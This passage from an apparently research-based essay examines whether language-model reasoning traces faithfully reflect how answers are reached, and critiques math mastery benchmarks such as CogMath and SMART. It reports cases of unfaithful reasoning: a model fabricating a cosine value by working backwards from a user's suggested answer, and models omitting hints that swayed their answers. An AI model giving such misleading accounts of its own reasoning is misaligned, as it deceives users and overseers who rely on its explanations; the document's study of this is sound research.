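When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Other models may use other methods. The research company Goodfire describes one that solves several smaller sums in parallel and keeps only a remainder from each. For 6 + 8, it works out separately that the total is even, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and ends in 4.

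The mismatch is easy to overstate, because Claude gave its explanation after the answer and in reply to a general question, which is the sort of report Ericsson and Simon distrust in people. But the example does show that a coder could correctly label a line of arithmetic such as "36 + 59 = 95" as Implement without learning anything about how the model did the addition.

Another example from the same research is more worrying, because the model wrote the misleading text before its answer. The user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and claimed to have got 4 by hand. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. It gave the value as 0.8, which the researchers traced to 4 ÷ 5. When they changed the user's answer, the model changed its cosine to match. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, it worked out the root correctly whatever answer the user suggested.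 Both solutions read like ordinary forward calculations, and the researchers could distinguish them only by changing the suggestion and looking inside the model.

### Influences that traces leave out

Researchers can run a similar test without looking inside the model. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced the answer, so a faithful trace should include it.

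*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledged hints that influenced their answers. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. The hints included a user's opinion and information the model was not supposed to have. They influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of those with a hint. In these runs, the rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time.

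These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young reports that three automatic methods of classifying the same runs gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on a user's opinion, agreement between methods fell as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance. Small differences between models are therefore unreliable, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to dismiss.

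A keyword search also found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the trace. Either way, a tester who reads only the final answer will miss many cases where a hint influenced it.

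Hint experiments mainly detect omissions. A model that leaves a user's opinion out of its trace may still have used the algebra in the trace to reach its answer. The results also come from general-knowledge and science questions, so the percentages may not apply to mathematics.

### Answers that form before the reasoning ends

If a model has already settled on an answer, the rest of its trace may only look like deliberation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to look for this in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the model's final answer from its internal activity. They also cut traces short and made the model answer immediately, and they had another model read the partial trace and identify which answer, if any, it had reached.

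On MMLU-Redux, a broad exam that mostly requires recall, the probe could predict the final answer long before the reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1's internal activity and its text became more informative at about the same rate. In one history question, the probe's confidence was above 90% before R1 had written a word, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In a programming question, R1 wrote at step 38 that the question was about a newer version of the language, and the probe's prediction changed along with the text.

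This pattern resembles the difference between exercises and problems. A trace seems to reveal more about how the model reached its answer when the model has to work the answer out. A tester who studies easy questions because their traces are simpler to code may be choosing the least informative traces.

Remarks such as "wait" were a somewhat better guide to the model's reasoning. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. About 2% of the steps in these traces contained backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realization, compared with 4.5% in the others. This evidence does not establish Boppana and colleagues' conclusion that such remarks are genuine when they appear. The remarks are more common when the model is unsure, but they also occur when it is confident, and the researchers found no consistent pattern in whether they came before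 or after a change in confidence.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on seven benchmarks, including the mathematics benchmark MATH. At each step, they estimated how strongly the model's internal activity favoured the correct answer and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text yet. The two matched on 61.9% of steps on average, and on between 53% and 74% of steps for MATH problems, depending on the model. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the internal estimate barely moved while the model kept writing.

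A low match doesn't always indicate pretence, however. A good derivation may state its answer only in the last line, even if the answer became predictable several lines earlier. Li, Yang and colleagues also report that the model's answer never changed during the steps where it seemed settled, but they had selected those steps because the internal estimate barely moved. Their more convincing evidence is that replacing the text of such steps with other text left the models' accuracy practically the same.

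*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports a similar result for a much larger model. More than 30% of the steps in Kimi-K2.6's solutions to MATH problems had almost no causal effect on its answer. The models tested largely maintained their performance when the half of the steps with the least effect was removed.

A useful check can look unnecessary in these experiments. If a student adds up a bill correctly and then adds it up again, the second sum doesn't change her answer, but it would have mattered if she had made a mistake. Similarly, if removing a verification step from a model's correct solution makes no difference, that doesn't show that the step is useless.

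### Sentences that change the answer

Some sentences in a reasoning trace do affect what follows. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. They chose ten difficult MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each, with about 144 sentences per trace.

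One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts towards 20, since there are five digits and each corresponds to four binary ones. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. Suppose the next sentence proposes converting the number to decimal as another way of counting. To measure the importance of that sentence, a researcher would do the following:

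1. Keep the trace up to that point and let the model continue 100 times without the sentence. Record the final answers.
2. Discard the runs in which the model immediately writes something similar, since they reveal little about what happens without the idea.
3. Add the original sentence, let the model continue another 100 times, and record those answers too.
4. Compare the two sets of answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if they have the same distribution and grows as they differ.

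For example, suppose the model answers 19 in 40% of the remaining runs without the sentence and in 80% of the runs with it, and answers 20 in all the others. The divergence is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

By this measure, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking, had more influence than sentences that calculated or recalled facts. But calculations produced the largest changes under an earlier method, in which the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a calculation may supply the answer even though an earlier plan had already made that calculation almost certain. The first result fits Schoenfeld's view that decisions about direction matter most, although it comes from 20 traces by one model, on problems chosen because their outcome was uncertain.

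A sentence can also influence an answer without truthfully describing how the model reached it. "The cosine is 0.8" would affect the next multiplication even if the model had worked backwards to get 0.8. Text can be useful to a model without being clear to people. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that training on R1's traces raised accuracy more than training on tidier explanations, although people rated R1's traces the hardest to understand.

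### Whether models work longest where people do

Another approach is to compare effort and ignore what the text says. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that models tended to write longer traces where people took longer on the same reasoning tasks. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found a similar match on tasks that involve finding the best explanation for some facts. Arthur chose these tasks because their form gives little clue to how hard they are. People and models also tended to make similar errors.

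This is evidence that the same things make a task hard for people and models, but not that they solve it in the same way. A person and a pocket calculator that multiplies by repeated addition would both take longer over 7 × 9 than over 7 × 2. In a reply to a critic, De Varda and colleagues argued that the length of a trace can track the effort of human thinking even if the trace is not faithful.

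*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that changing the effort setting on two GPT-OSS models did not change how well their token counts matched human effort. Researchers can learn more by comparing the choices people and machines make as well as how long they reason. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) fitted a single behavioural model to both, with separate parameters for features such as memory and strategy. It found that longer reasoning made the machines' strategies more like those of humans.

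### People and models on the same problems

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, directly compared human speech with machine text. They wrote 30 problems that require no special knowledge: ten story problems, ten that asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten open-ended cases. People recruited online thought aloud while solving some of them, producing 1,346 transcripts, and 15 models each solved all 30. GPT-4.1 then scored every transcript and model trace from 0 to 2 on 28 elements of reasoning, such as verification, backtracking and awareness of one's own limits. The researchers adjusted the scores for length.

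Every element that people used also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 were more common there. People more often mentioned their own abilities and circumstances. Some of the difference must come from comparing speech with writing, since people don't say well-practised steps aloud.

The comparison between correct and incorrect attempts is more useful to a tester:

| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
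|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Verification | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

People's reasoning usually sounded less coherent when their answers were wrong, while the models' reasoning sounded almost as coherent as when they were right. A teacher who relies on muddled explanations to spot mistakes would therefore miss many of a model's. Verification, however, distinguished correct from incorrect attempts more sharply in models than in people.

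The link between verification and success may partly reflect the mix of problems, because the models verified much less on open-ended problems, where they couldn't recalculate an answer. The grading may also have favoured attempts that resembled a model's writing, because GPT-4.1 judged correctness against a response written by Claude when a problem had no checkable answer. The averages imply that about four in five model attempts counted as correct, compared with about two in five human attempts.

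Li, Kargupta and colleagues also examined the order of the elements. In a larger collection of model traces, the sequence most associated with success on routine calculations began with picking out the relevant information, as Pólya would recommend, but models most often started by deriving. On the story problems among the 30 shared problems, however, both people and models typically began their successful attempts by deriving. Telling the strongest models to follow the successful sequence raised their accuracy on story problems by 7.2 percentage points. The gain on routine calculations was 1.2 points, well within the margin of error.

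### What a "verify" label allows a tester to infer

If coders agree on a Verify label, a tester can say that the trace contains text that reads like a check. Across many traces, the label may also help predict success, but testers need an experiment to support any claim about what the check did.

The short solution about writing 15 as a sum of consecutive positive integers ends with the check 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. To test whether the model is adding, a tester could change an earlier line so that the run of five starts at 2 instead of 1, and let the model continue. The sum is now 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 20. If the model writes 20 and goes back to find the mistake, the check depends on the numbers and affects what the model does next. If it writes "= 15" and continues, it has only produced the form of a check. The tester should repeat this many times, with different errors and with unaltered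 traces for comparison, because a model may also detect a planted error by rereading the line.

Some evidence suggests that written reasoning includes real corrections. In the traces studied in *ReasoningFlow* (2026), accuracy rose from 64% to 84% on steps that a model explicitly corrected after a local check. But these figures cover only checks that led to a correction, not those that approved a wrong step.

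This experiment requires a tester to edit the trace and let the model continue from there, which is straightforward with open-weight models such as R1. When a developer hides the trace, the tester can instead include a flawed solution in the question and ask the model whether it is right. However, this tests how well the model reviews a solution it is given, and it may review its own work differently.

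## A nine-part test of mastery, worked through on one problem

A tester can also ask the model more questions about the same problem, without examining its reasoning trace. Liu and colleagues do this in CogMath, where a model has to pass all nine added questions to get credit for mastery.

The example problem is to find the cost of fencing a rectangular garden 6 m long and 4 m wide, when fencing costs €5 per metre. The perimeter is 6 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 20 m, so the answer is €100. This is routine for most adults, but so are many of the questions in GSM8K.

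### The nine questions

The table applies each of CogMath's nine kinds of question to the garden.

| Stage | Kind of question | Garden version | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Paraphrase | What would you pay to put a fence around a rectangular plot measuring 6 m by 4 m, at €5 a metre? | €100 |
| Comprehension | Scrambled words | long rectangular 6 m A is garden and wide 4 m. €5 metre costs per Fencing. cost How garden it to does the fence much whole? | Anything except €100 |
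| Comprehension | Missing condition | The original without the width | Anything except €100 |
| Comprehension | Redundant condition | The original, plus "The gardener measured the garden twice to make sure" | €100 |
| Solving | New setting | Ribbon costs €5 per metre. How much does it cost to edge a 6 m by 4 m banner? | €100 |
| Solving | New numbers | The garden is 8 m by 5 m and fencing costs €3 per metre | €78 |
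| Solving | Redefined concept | Assume that the perimeter of a rectangle is three times the sum of its length and width | €150 |
| Summarization | Explaining a step | Why does the garden need 20 m of fencing? | It has two sides of 6 m and two of 4 m |
| Summarization | Working backwards | The garden is 6 m long and the fence cost €100. How wide is the garden? | 4 m |

With the redefined perimeter, the solver calculates 3 × (6 + 4) = 30 m and multiplies by €5. To work backwards, she divides €100 by €5 to get 20 m of fence, halves that to get 10 m for one length and one width, and subtracts 6.

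The questions differ in how well they guard against memorization. Liu and colleagues require the new setting to keep the original numbers, so the answer is still €100. A model that had memorized "fence, 6, 4, 5, €100" could therefore pass the paraphrase, the redundant condition and perhaps the banner. It would fail the scrambled and incomplete versions if it gave the memorized answer. The new numbers, the redefined perimeter and the backward question require it to calculate something new.

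### How GPT-4 writes the test

Writing these questions by hand for thousands of problems would take too long, so Liu and colleagues give the work to three agents. Each agent is GPT-4 with its own instructions:

1. The Inquiry agent writes a question of the required kind.
2. The Judge agent compares it with the original problem and accepts or rejects it. For example, it should reject a new-numbers question that also turns the dog in the original into a cat. The Inquiry agent gets up to ten tries. If they all fail, the testers leave that kind of question out for that problem, and the model only has to pass the others.
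3. The Reference agent writes the correct answer if the question needs a new one.

A simple program scrambles the words, so that question needs no Judge. The paraphrase and the redundant condition keep the original answer, and the answer to the backward question is the hidden number. The Reference agent answers the remaining four kinds of question. It can consult the original solution for three of them, but for the redefined concept it is given only the new question.

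### Scores from 2023 to early 2025

Liu and colleagues applied the test to 1,319 problems from GSM8K, 5,000 from MATH, and 6,353 from MExam, a set they collected from 50 Chinese exercise books covering all school years. The table shows the percentage of original problems each model solved, followed by the percentage it mastered. All these models are now old, so the scores don't represent current models.

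| Model | MATH | GSM8K | MExam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.8 → 39.3 | 95.4 → 67.1 | 80.7 → 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 74.7 → 36.8 | 95.1 → 64.6 | 85.5 → 34.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.5 → 29.1 | 92.2 → 50.0 | 73.9 → 33.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.2 → 17.6 | 83.8 → 42.4 | 53.1 → 19.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10.6 → 0.8 | 44.6 → 6.4 | 26.7 → 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.2 → 44.8 | 96.7 → 70.3 | not tested |

R1, the newest model and the only reasoning model in the table, solved almost every MATH problem, but its mastery rate was only 5.5 percentage points higher than GPT-4's.

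Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary scores overestimate the models' mathematical ability by "30%-40%", meaning percentage points, but the drops vary more widely than that. On MATH, Llama 2 lost only 9.8 points, because its ordinary score was just 10.6, while R1 lost 53.4. As a share of their ordinary MATH scores, GPT-4 lost nearly half and Llama 2 lost more than nine-tenths.

A drop of any size shows that the higher score was an overestimate only if the lower score is accurate. Its accuracy depends on the rule for combining the nine results, the quality of the questions and answers, and how people who have mastered a problem would score.

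### The arithmetic of passing everything

Suppose a student has a 95% chance of passing each of the nine questions, independently of the others. Her chance of passing all nine is 0.95⁹, or about 63%. If each question counted separately, she would score 95% on average. To have a 90% chance of passing all nine, she would need a 98.8% chance of passing each one.

Her failures may not be independent, so her mastery score depends on how they are distributed across problems as well as on how many she has. If she failed all nine questions on the same 5% of problems, she would master the other 95%. If she never failed more than one question about the same problem, she would master only 55%.

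GPT-4's failures on the nine questions tended to fall on the same problems. On MATH, its pass rate ranged from 58.9% for scrambled words to 94.3% for explaining a step. If the nine results had been independent, it would have mastered about 3.5% of the problems, but it mastered 39.3%. This supports the test because it suggests that questions about the same problem have something in common. That may only be the problem's difficulty, though, since a problem with hard algebra tends to stay hard when reworded.

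For GPT-4, most of the supposed overestimate comes from the rule requiring nine passes out of nine. Its nine pass rates on MATH average 69.6%, about six points below its score on the original problems, and the rule accounts for the other 30 points of the drop. On GSM8K, they average 84.8%, so about 11 points of the drop come from the questions and 18 from the rule.

These averages are approximate because the published figures conflict. GPT-4 reportedly passed the scrambled question for 69.2% of GSM8K problems, but passed the whole comprehension stage, which includes that question, for 85.1%. A model can't pass all four of the stage's questions more often than it passes any one of them. The figures may come from different runs, or the stage scores may leave something out.

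### Faulty questions and answers

Liu and colleagues had five people with undergraduate degrees check the agents' work. On 500 randomly chosen problems, between 95.0% and 99.2% of the questions matched their intended kind. On another 500, between 95.2% and 98.6% of the Reference agent's answers were right.

Each of these rates is good, but a model has to answer all the questions. If faults are independent, multiplying the eight rates for questions and the four for answers gives 71%, so about three problems in ten would have at least one faulty question or answer. If the faults fell in the same few problems, as many as 95% of problems could be free of them. If no problem had more than one, 66% would be.

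A faulty question doesn't always make a solver fail. If a paraphrase of the garden problem accidentally turns the fence into a hedge, the answer is still €100. A wrong reference answer is more serious, because a solver who answers correctly will usually fail. Multiplying the four rates for reference answers gives 87%, so even a perfect solver could expect to fail about 13% of problems because of wrong reference answers. This would explain only a small part of R1's drop on MATH.

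A more serious doubt is whether the redefined-concept question has a reliable answer key. GPT-4 wrote the key by solving the question, and it also took the test. If 95.2% of the key is right, as the human check found, GPT-4 should have passed nearly every time, but it passed on 79.2% of GSM8K problems and only 61.1% of MATH problems. The instructions for the key asked for step-by-step work, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-4's mastery score on MATH fell slightly, from 39.3% to 38.0%, when Liu and colleagues told it to answer the whole test step by step. More likely, many of the redefined MATH questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key, and the human checkers saw a sample that included easier problems.

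This affects how to interpret R1's score. R1 passed the redefined-concept question on only 61.7% of the problems it had originally solved, and Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that models memorize knowledge instead of adapting it. But R1 solved 98.2% of the original MATH problems, while GPT-4 solved 75.8%, so when the two disagree about a redefined problem, there is little reason to assume GPT-4 is right. Someone would have to solve a sample of the disputed questions by hand to find out which model is correct.

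The garden problem shows how easily a redefinition can go wrong. If the Inquiry agent writes that the perimeter is "three times length plus width", a reader could calculate 3 × (6 + 4) = 30 m, for a cost of €150, or 3 × 6 + 4 = 22 m, for a cost of €110. She could also object that the garden still needs 20 m of fence, however the perimeter is defined. All three answers are defensible, but only one can match the answer key.

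A redefinition can also be too lenient. If the garden were 6 m by 3 m and the new rule made the perimeter equal to length times width, both the old and the new perimeter would be 18 m, and a model could use the old rule and still pass. The Judge's instructions include checking whether the two problems use similar knowledge, but not whether the answer has changed. Such coincidences can be common. In *MatheMagic* (2025), a test that uses altered arithmetic, the altered rule gave the ordinary answer to 400 of the 2,025 questions. On one version of the test, the model Qwen2.5 72B, given no examples, scored 19.8% on the full set and 0% with those questions removed.

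### Credit for wrong answers

For scrambled and incomplete problems, the correct response is to say that the problem can't be solved, but CogMath passes any answer that differs from the answer to the original problem.

Suppose the tester leaves out the garden's width. These responses would all pass:

- "The cost can't be determined without the width."
- "If the width is w metres, the cost is 60 + 10w euros."
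- "€120", from a model that assumes the garden is square.
- "€35", from a model that adds 6 and 1 for no reason and multiplies by 5.

The first two show understanding, the third is a guess, and the last is nonsense. Only "€100" fails.

Under this rule, a model can therefore score higher by making more mistakes. Suppose two models never detect a missing condition and always try to reconstruct the original problem. One reconstructs and solves it 90% of the time, so it passes 10% of these questions. The other succeeds only 50% of the time, so it passes half of them and gets a higher comprehension score despite being the worse solver.

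The published results at least partly fit this pattern. On MATH, GPT-4 passed the missing-condition question for 59.6% of problems, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 76.4% for Gemini 1.5. On GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 65.7%, GPT-3.5 72.8% and Gemini 1.5 98.5%. When Liu and colleagues counted only the problems each model had originally solved, the small models Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B did better on scrambled and incomplete problems than GPT-4 and the other three larger commercial models.

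Liu and colleagues suspect that the models have trained mostly on solvable problems, and that may well be the cause. But a weaker model is also more likely to make a mistake on a damaged version of a problem it can solve, which counts as a pass. Gemini's 98.5% could mean that it detected nearly every gap or that it filled the gaps with wrong numbers. Counting how many passing answers identify the problem as unsolvable would show which explanation matters more.

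GPT-4's pass rate on missing conditions in GSM8K also rose, from 65.7% to 75.4%, when it was given one worked example of the same kind of question. Some of its failures may therefore have come from not treating "unsolvable" as an acceptable answer, rather than from failing to detect the missing condition.

An earlier test, from *Is Your Model Really A Good Math Reasoner?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), avoided the scoring problem by making the model label each problem "answerable" or "unanswerable". The test included both kinds, and its score penalized missed cases and false alarms, so a model couldn't do well by calling everything unanswerable. People also checked every generated item, and about 15% failed. CogMath could adopt the same labels without changing its questions, though that wouldn't settle whether scrambled text is a fair test of a machine.

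### No human scores

Liu and colleagues justify the all-nine rule by arguing that a person who has truly mastered a problem performs well on every dimension. However, they don't report giving the test to anyone. The five annotators only checked the questions and answers.

So nobody knows how often a person who can work out the cost of the fence would pass all nine questions. She might slip on the arithmetic, unscramble the scrambled version and answer €100, or refuse to accept the new definition of a perimeter. If people who clearly understand a problem pass all nine only 70% of the time, then GPT-4's 67.1% on GSM8K would be close to the score that mastery produces on this test.

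Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give one of the few human figures for a comparable test in *UGMathBench*. They built their benchmark from a university's online homework system, which gives students randomized versions of each problem to discourage copying. For 100 of the problems, they checked student records, which covered 99 to 1,537 students per problem. On average, 56.5% of first attempts and 96.1% of final attempts were correct.

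Each student needed only one correct version and could try again, so these figures don't show how many would have solved every version. But even if a student could answer any question correctly 96.1% of the time, and her mistakes were independent, she would get all nine right only 70% of the time. Researchers could easily collect a proper baseline from people who had solved the original problems. They could mix the nine questions from each problem with those from many others, so that one answer didn't reveal another, and count how many people got all nine right for each problem.

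### The evidence from new exam questions

Liu and colleagues' best reply is that the drop also appears on MExam, which they say none of the models had trained on. GPT-4 fell from 80.7% to 36.4% on MExam, a larger drop than on MATH. They argue that memorized benchmark questions can't fully explain the drop, and that giving models more new problems may not be enough to reveal their true ability.

The first conclusion is reasonable if the exercise books were absent from the training data, though school exam questions often appear in more than one place. The second is harder to accept, because if GPT-4 answers 81% of new exam questions correctly, that is good evidence that it can answer such questions. A strict pass rule also lowers scores on both new and old problems, so the drop on MExam doesn't show that the rule measures ability better.

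Particular questions provide better evidence of a weakness. GPT-4 solved 75.8% of the original MATH problems but only 63.2% of the versions with new numbers. This variant needs no unusual conventions, and the human checkers found 96.8% of its reference answers correct. Some of the gap may arise because competition problems use numbers chosen to make the algebra work out neatly, but a 12.6-point difference suggests that the GPT-4 of 2023 was less reliable on hard problems than its score implied. On GSM8K, the gap was only 3.3 points. These conclusions are more modest than the claim of a 30-to-40-point overestimate, but they are easier to defend.

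### A four-part test based on Pólya

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, apply a similar rule to newer models. They base four tasks on Pólya's four steps and use 2,000 problems, from simple word problems to a competition for high-school students. For the garden, the tasks would look roughly like this:

- For understanding, the model fills in a form that lists the goal, the known and unknown quantities, how they are related, and any irrelevant information.
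- For reasoning, it writes the problem in a formal language, and a separate program solves it.
- For arithmetic, it works out 2 × (6 + 4) × 5.
- For review, it reads a flawed solution, such as "6 + 4 = 10, so the fence costs 10 × €5 = €50". It has to name the type of error from a list of six and then correct the solution.

Hou and colleagues call the percentage of problems on which a model passes all four tasks its All-Pass Score. OpenAI's o3 had the highest, at 64.9%, although it got 91.4% of the final answers right. GPT-5 had an All-Pass Score of 61.2% and got 94.5% of the final answers right. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 57.1% and 97.9%.

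Most of the loss comes from the review task. GPT-5 passed 93.4% of the reasoning tasks and 98.5% of the arithmetic ones, but only 66.9% of the review tasks, so its All-Pass Score could not have been higher than 66.9%. A model also fails the review task if it changes the €50 to €100 but calls the mistake an arithmetic error instead of an omitted step. The All-Pass Score may therefore depend largely on whether a model classifies errors the way Hou and colleagues do.

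SMART's published figures have a conflict like CogMath's. For six of the 22 models, the All-Pass Score is higher than the pass rate for the review task alone, which is impossible under the rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, has an All-Pass Score of 38.7% but passed only 35.9% of the review tasks.

Hou and colleagues ran a check that CogMath lacks. They ranked the 22 models on each task and compared the rankings to see whether the tasks measure different things. The correlation was 0.06 between understanding and arithmetic and 0.67 between reasoning and arithmetic. They conclude that the tasks measure relatively independent abilities. But the understanding scores all fall between 88.6% and 95.9%, which leaves little room to rank the models. Some arithmetic scores are also hard to believe. GPT-4.1 got 45.7% of the bare calculations right, while the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 62.2%. This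 gap seems to reflect how the models responded to the question format more than how well they can multiply.

### Other pass rules

The all-or-nothing rule is older than CogMath. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) turned MATH problems into templates and counted a problem as solved only if the model answered three versions correctly. GPT-4 solved 1,299 problems in their original form and 541 in all three versions. But the three versions were identical for 239 of those 541, because the researchers had found no way to vary the problem. Xu and colleagues also require correct answers to three versions, and the best model they tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, did so on 56.3% of problems.

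Xu and colleagues call the difference between a model's average score and its all-versions score the "reasoning gap", and say that a model with true reasoning would have a gap of zero. A perfect solver would have no gap, but neither would a model that got everything wrong. A student who understands every problem but makes an occasional slip will have a gap. In their error analysis, Xu and colleagues found that calculation errors were a major cause of o1-mini's failures.

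Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by scoring the same answers under several rules. *VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) reports both an average score and an all-correct score for up to five versions of each competition problem. *Benchmarking LLMs' Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds an intermediate rule, which requires correct answers to the original problem and at least four of five variants. The table shows their results for some models alongside the CogMath figures for GPT-4.

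| Test and model | Original problems | Average over variants | Original and at least 4 of 5 variants | All variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues: o4-mini-high, AIME 2025 | 93.4 | 87.0 | – | 76.7 |
| Yao and colleagues: DAPO-Qwen-32B, AMC 2023 | 92.3 | 85.7 | – | 69.8 |
| Hong and colleagues: o3-mini, MATH | 97.4 | 92.5 | 87.8 | 82.6 |
| Hong and colleagues: GPT-4o, MATH | 83.5 | 76.7 | 63.5 | 57.4 |
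| Liu and colleagues: GPT-4, MATH | 75.8 | 69.6 | – | 39.3 |
| Liu and colleagues: GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.4 | 84.8 | – | 67.1 |

In every row, the drop from the original problems to the average is smaller than the drop from the average to the all-correct score. Changing the problems lowered these models' scores by 5 to 11 points, and requiring a perfect set lowered them by another 10 to 30. Yao and colleagues recommend the all-correct score as the main result, because a model that understands a problem should solve it consistently. That score is useful to someone who plans to rely on the model without checking its answers. But a low all-correct score can come from many scattered slips or from a few problems the model doesn't understand at all, and a reader also needs the average to tell these apart.

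Educational testers have a more flexible approach, called cognitive diagnosis. *A statistical framework for dynamic cognitive diagnosis in digital learning environments* (2025) describes a widely used version, the DINA model. It shares CogMath's assumption that a student needs every required skill to answer a question, but adds the possibility that a student who has all the skills may slip, or that one who lacks a skill may guess right. Each question has its own slip rate and guess rate, which researchers estimate from many people's answers. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same model to machines.

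A simplified calculation shows the difference. Suppose half of all solvers have mastered the garden problem. Those who have pass each of the nine questions 95% of the time, and those who haven't still pass each one 60% of the time, because several of the questions are easy. The rates are invented, and the results are independent once we know whether a solver has mastered the problem. The tester compares how likely each result is for the two groups:

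| Questions passed | Probability that the solver has mastered the problem |
|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 98% |
| 8 of 9 | 83% |
| 7 of 9 | 28% |

CogMath would fail a solver with eight passes, although she has probably mastered the problem. With seven passes, she probably hasn't.

The same method can expose bad questions. If weaker solvers pass the missing-condition question more often than stronger ones, its estimated guess rate may exceed the pass rate of solvers who have mastered the problem. A pass would then count as evidence against mastery, so the tester would know to rewrite the question or its scoring rule. The method requires answers from many solvers, ideally including people, and the result depends on the tester's list of required skills. A tester without enough data can at least publish the pass rate for each question, the average, and the number of problems with exactly one failure.

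## Testing understanding by changing the problem

A pass rate on one kind of variant is hard to interpret without knowing what the change demands of a solver and how well people cope with it. Psychologists and educators tested people with changed problems decades before anyone tested machines this way, and people often did badly. In one famous study, most of the children answered a question that has no answer. Designers of machine tests tend to compare models with an imagined person who is more careful than the people psychologists have studied.

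### Wording

Suppose Alice has 5 apples and the question is how many Bob has. The problem can state either that Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice or that Alice has 3 more apples than Bob. Bob has 2 apples either way, but the word "more" suggests addition, so a solver who relies on keywords will answer 8 to the second version. Psychologists call the first version consistent and the second inconsistent. A solver who gets both right has probably worked out who has more apples, while one who gets only the consistent version right may just have spotted "fewer" and subtracted.

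Hegarty, Mayer and Monk (1995), in *Comprehension of Arithmetic Word-Problems*, proposed that unsuccessful solvers calculate directly from a problem's numbers and keywords, a strategy known as direct translation, while successful solvers build a model of the situation and plan from that. Eye-tracking supported the idea, because unsuccessful solvers looked more at the numbers and at words such as "more" and "less". A second experiment, which tested how well each group remembered a problem's meaning and its exact wording, also supported it. Researchers have found the effect in university students as well as children.

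Some wrong answers come from misunderstanding the problem rather than grabbing keywords. In *The role of understanding in solving word problems*, children recalled problems before or after solving them, and made up the final question for problems that lacked one. Their errors tended to be correct solutions to the problem as they had misunderstood it. Children can also struggle with a question in one wording that they can answer in another. *Semantic congruence in arithmetic* describes an experiment by Hudson with 5 birds and 3 worms. Kindergarteners had much more trouble with "How many more birds than worms are there?" than with "How many birds won't get a worm?"

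Language models have shown the same weakness. Opedal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving*, wrote 500 pairs of problems that differed only in whether one sentence was consistent or inconsistent. Every model did worse on the inconsistent versions, and the difference was statistically significant in 20 of 23 tests. When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned step by step, it solved 90.4% of the consistent problems and 72.4% of the inconsistent ones. Step-by-step reasoning made most models more accurate but usually widened the gap. In *More or Less Wrong* (2025), the models' comparisons shifted towards the word used in the question, such as "more" or "less". Step-by-step reasoning reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

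The models may have learned this bias from problems that people wrote. In three public collections, Opedal and colleagues found 15 consistent comparisons and only 3 inconsistent ones, though this is a very small sample. They also found that GPT-3.5, when asked to correct the grammar of their problems, turned inconsistent sentences into consistent ones. Using a model to write paraphrases, as CogMath does, may therefore remove the difficulty that the tester wanted to keep.

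Strong models no longer have much trouble with word problems in ordinary wording. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) gave 287 word problems to five OpenAI models, five times each, and coded the answers by hand. On the 213 standard problems, which need only simple arithmetic with the numbers given, o3 was right every time. Koedinger and Nathan (2004) cite a study by Mayer in which even well-practised people made errors on 7% of word problems and 4% of the matching equations. A solver can therefore understand reworded problems and still get a few wrong.

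### Irrelevant facts

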